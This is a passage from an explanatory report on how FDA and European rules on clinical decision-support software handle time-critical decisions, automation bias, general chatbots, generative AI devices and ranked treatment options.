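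The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the professional won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds in its guidance that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper. The medical evidence on that point is thin. In a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown didn't change the number of harmful switches, though it was associated with larger errors. The FDA's rule makes sense whether or not haste makes doctors more trusting, because they still need time to check the software's recommendations. However, it's uncertain how widely the rule applies, since "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings, according to National Law Review.

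Neither the European nor the American rule clearly covers a doctor who asks a general chatbot about a patient, because both depend on what the developer intends the software to do. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper would rate risk by how strongly a tool directs its user and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA paper changes no policy and leaves open which generative AI tools count as devices.

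Existing FDA guidance helps with preference-sensitive decisions because software has to list the options, when several are reasonable, to stay outside regulation. But the list can be in order of priority, and a patient or doctor may treat the first item as the recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA says it won't enforce its device requirements just because software recommends that option alone, provided the software meets the other conditions.

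The FDA's example of acceptable software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease based on the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details, and shows how the patient matches the criteria in practice guidelines. A doctor could check all of that without learning whether an 84-year-old woman would accept several hospital visits a week to live longer.
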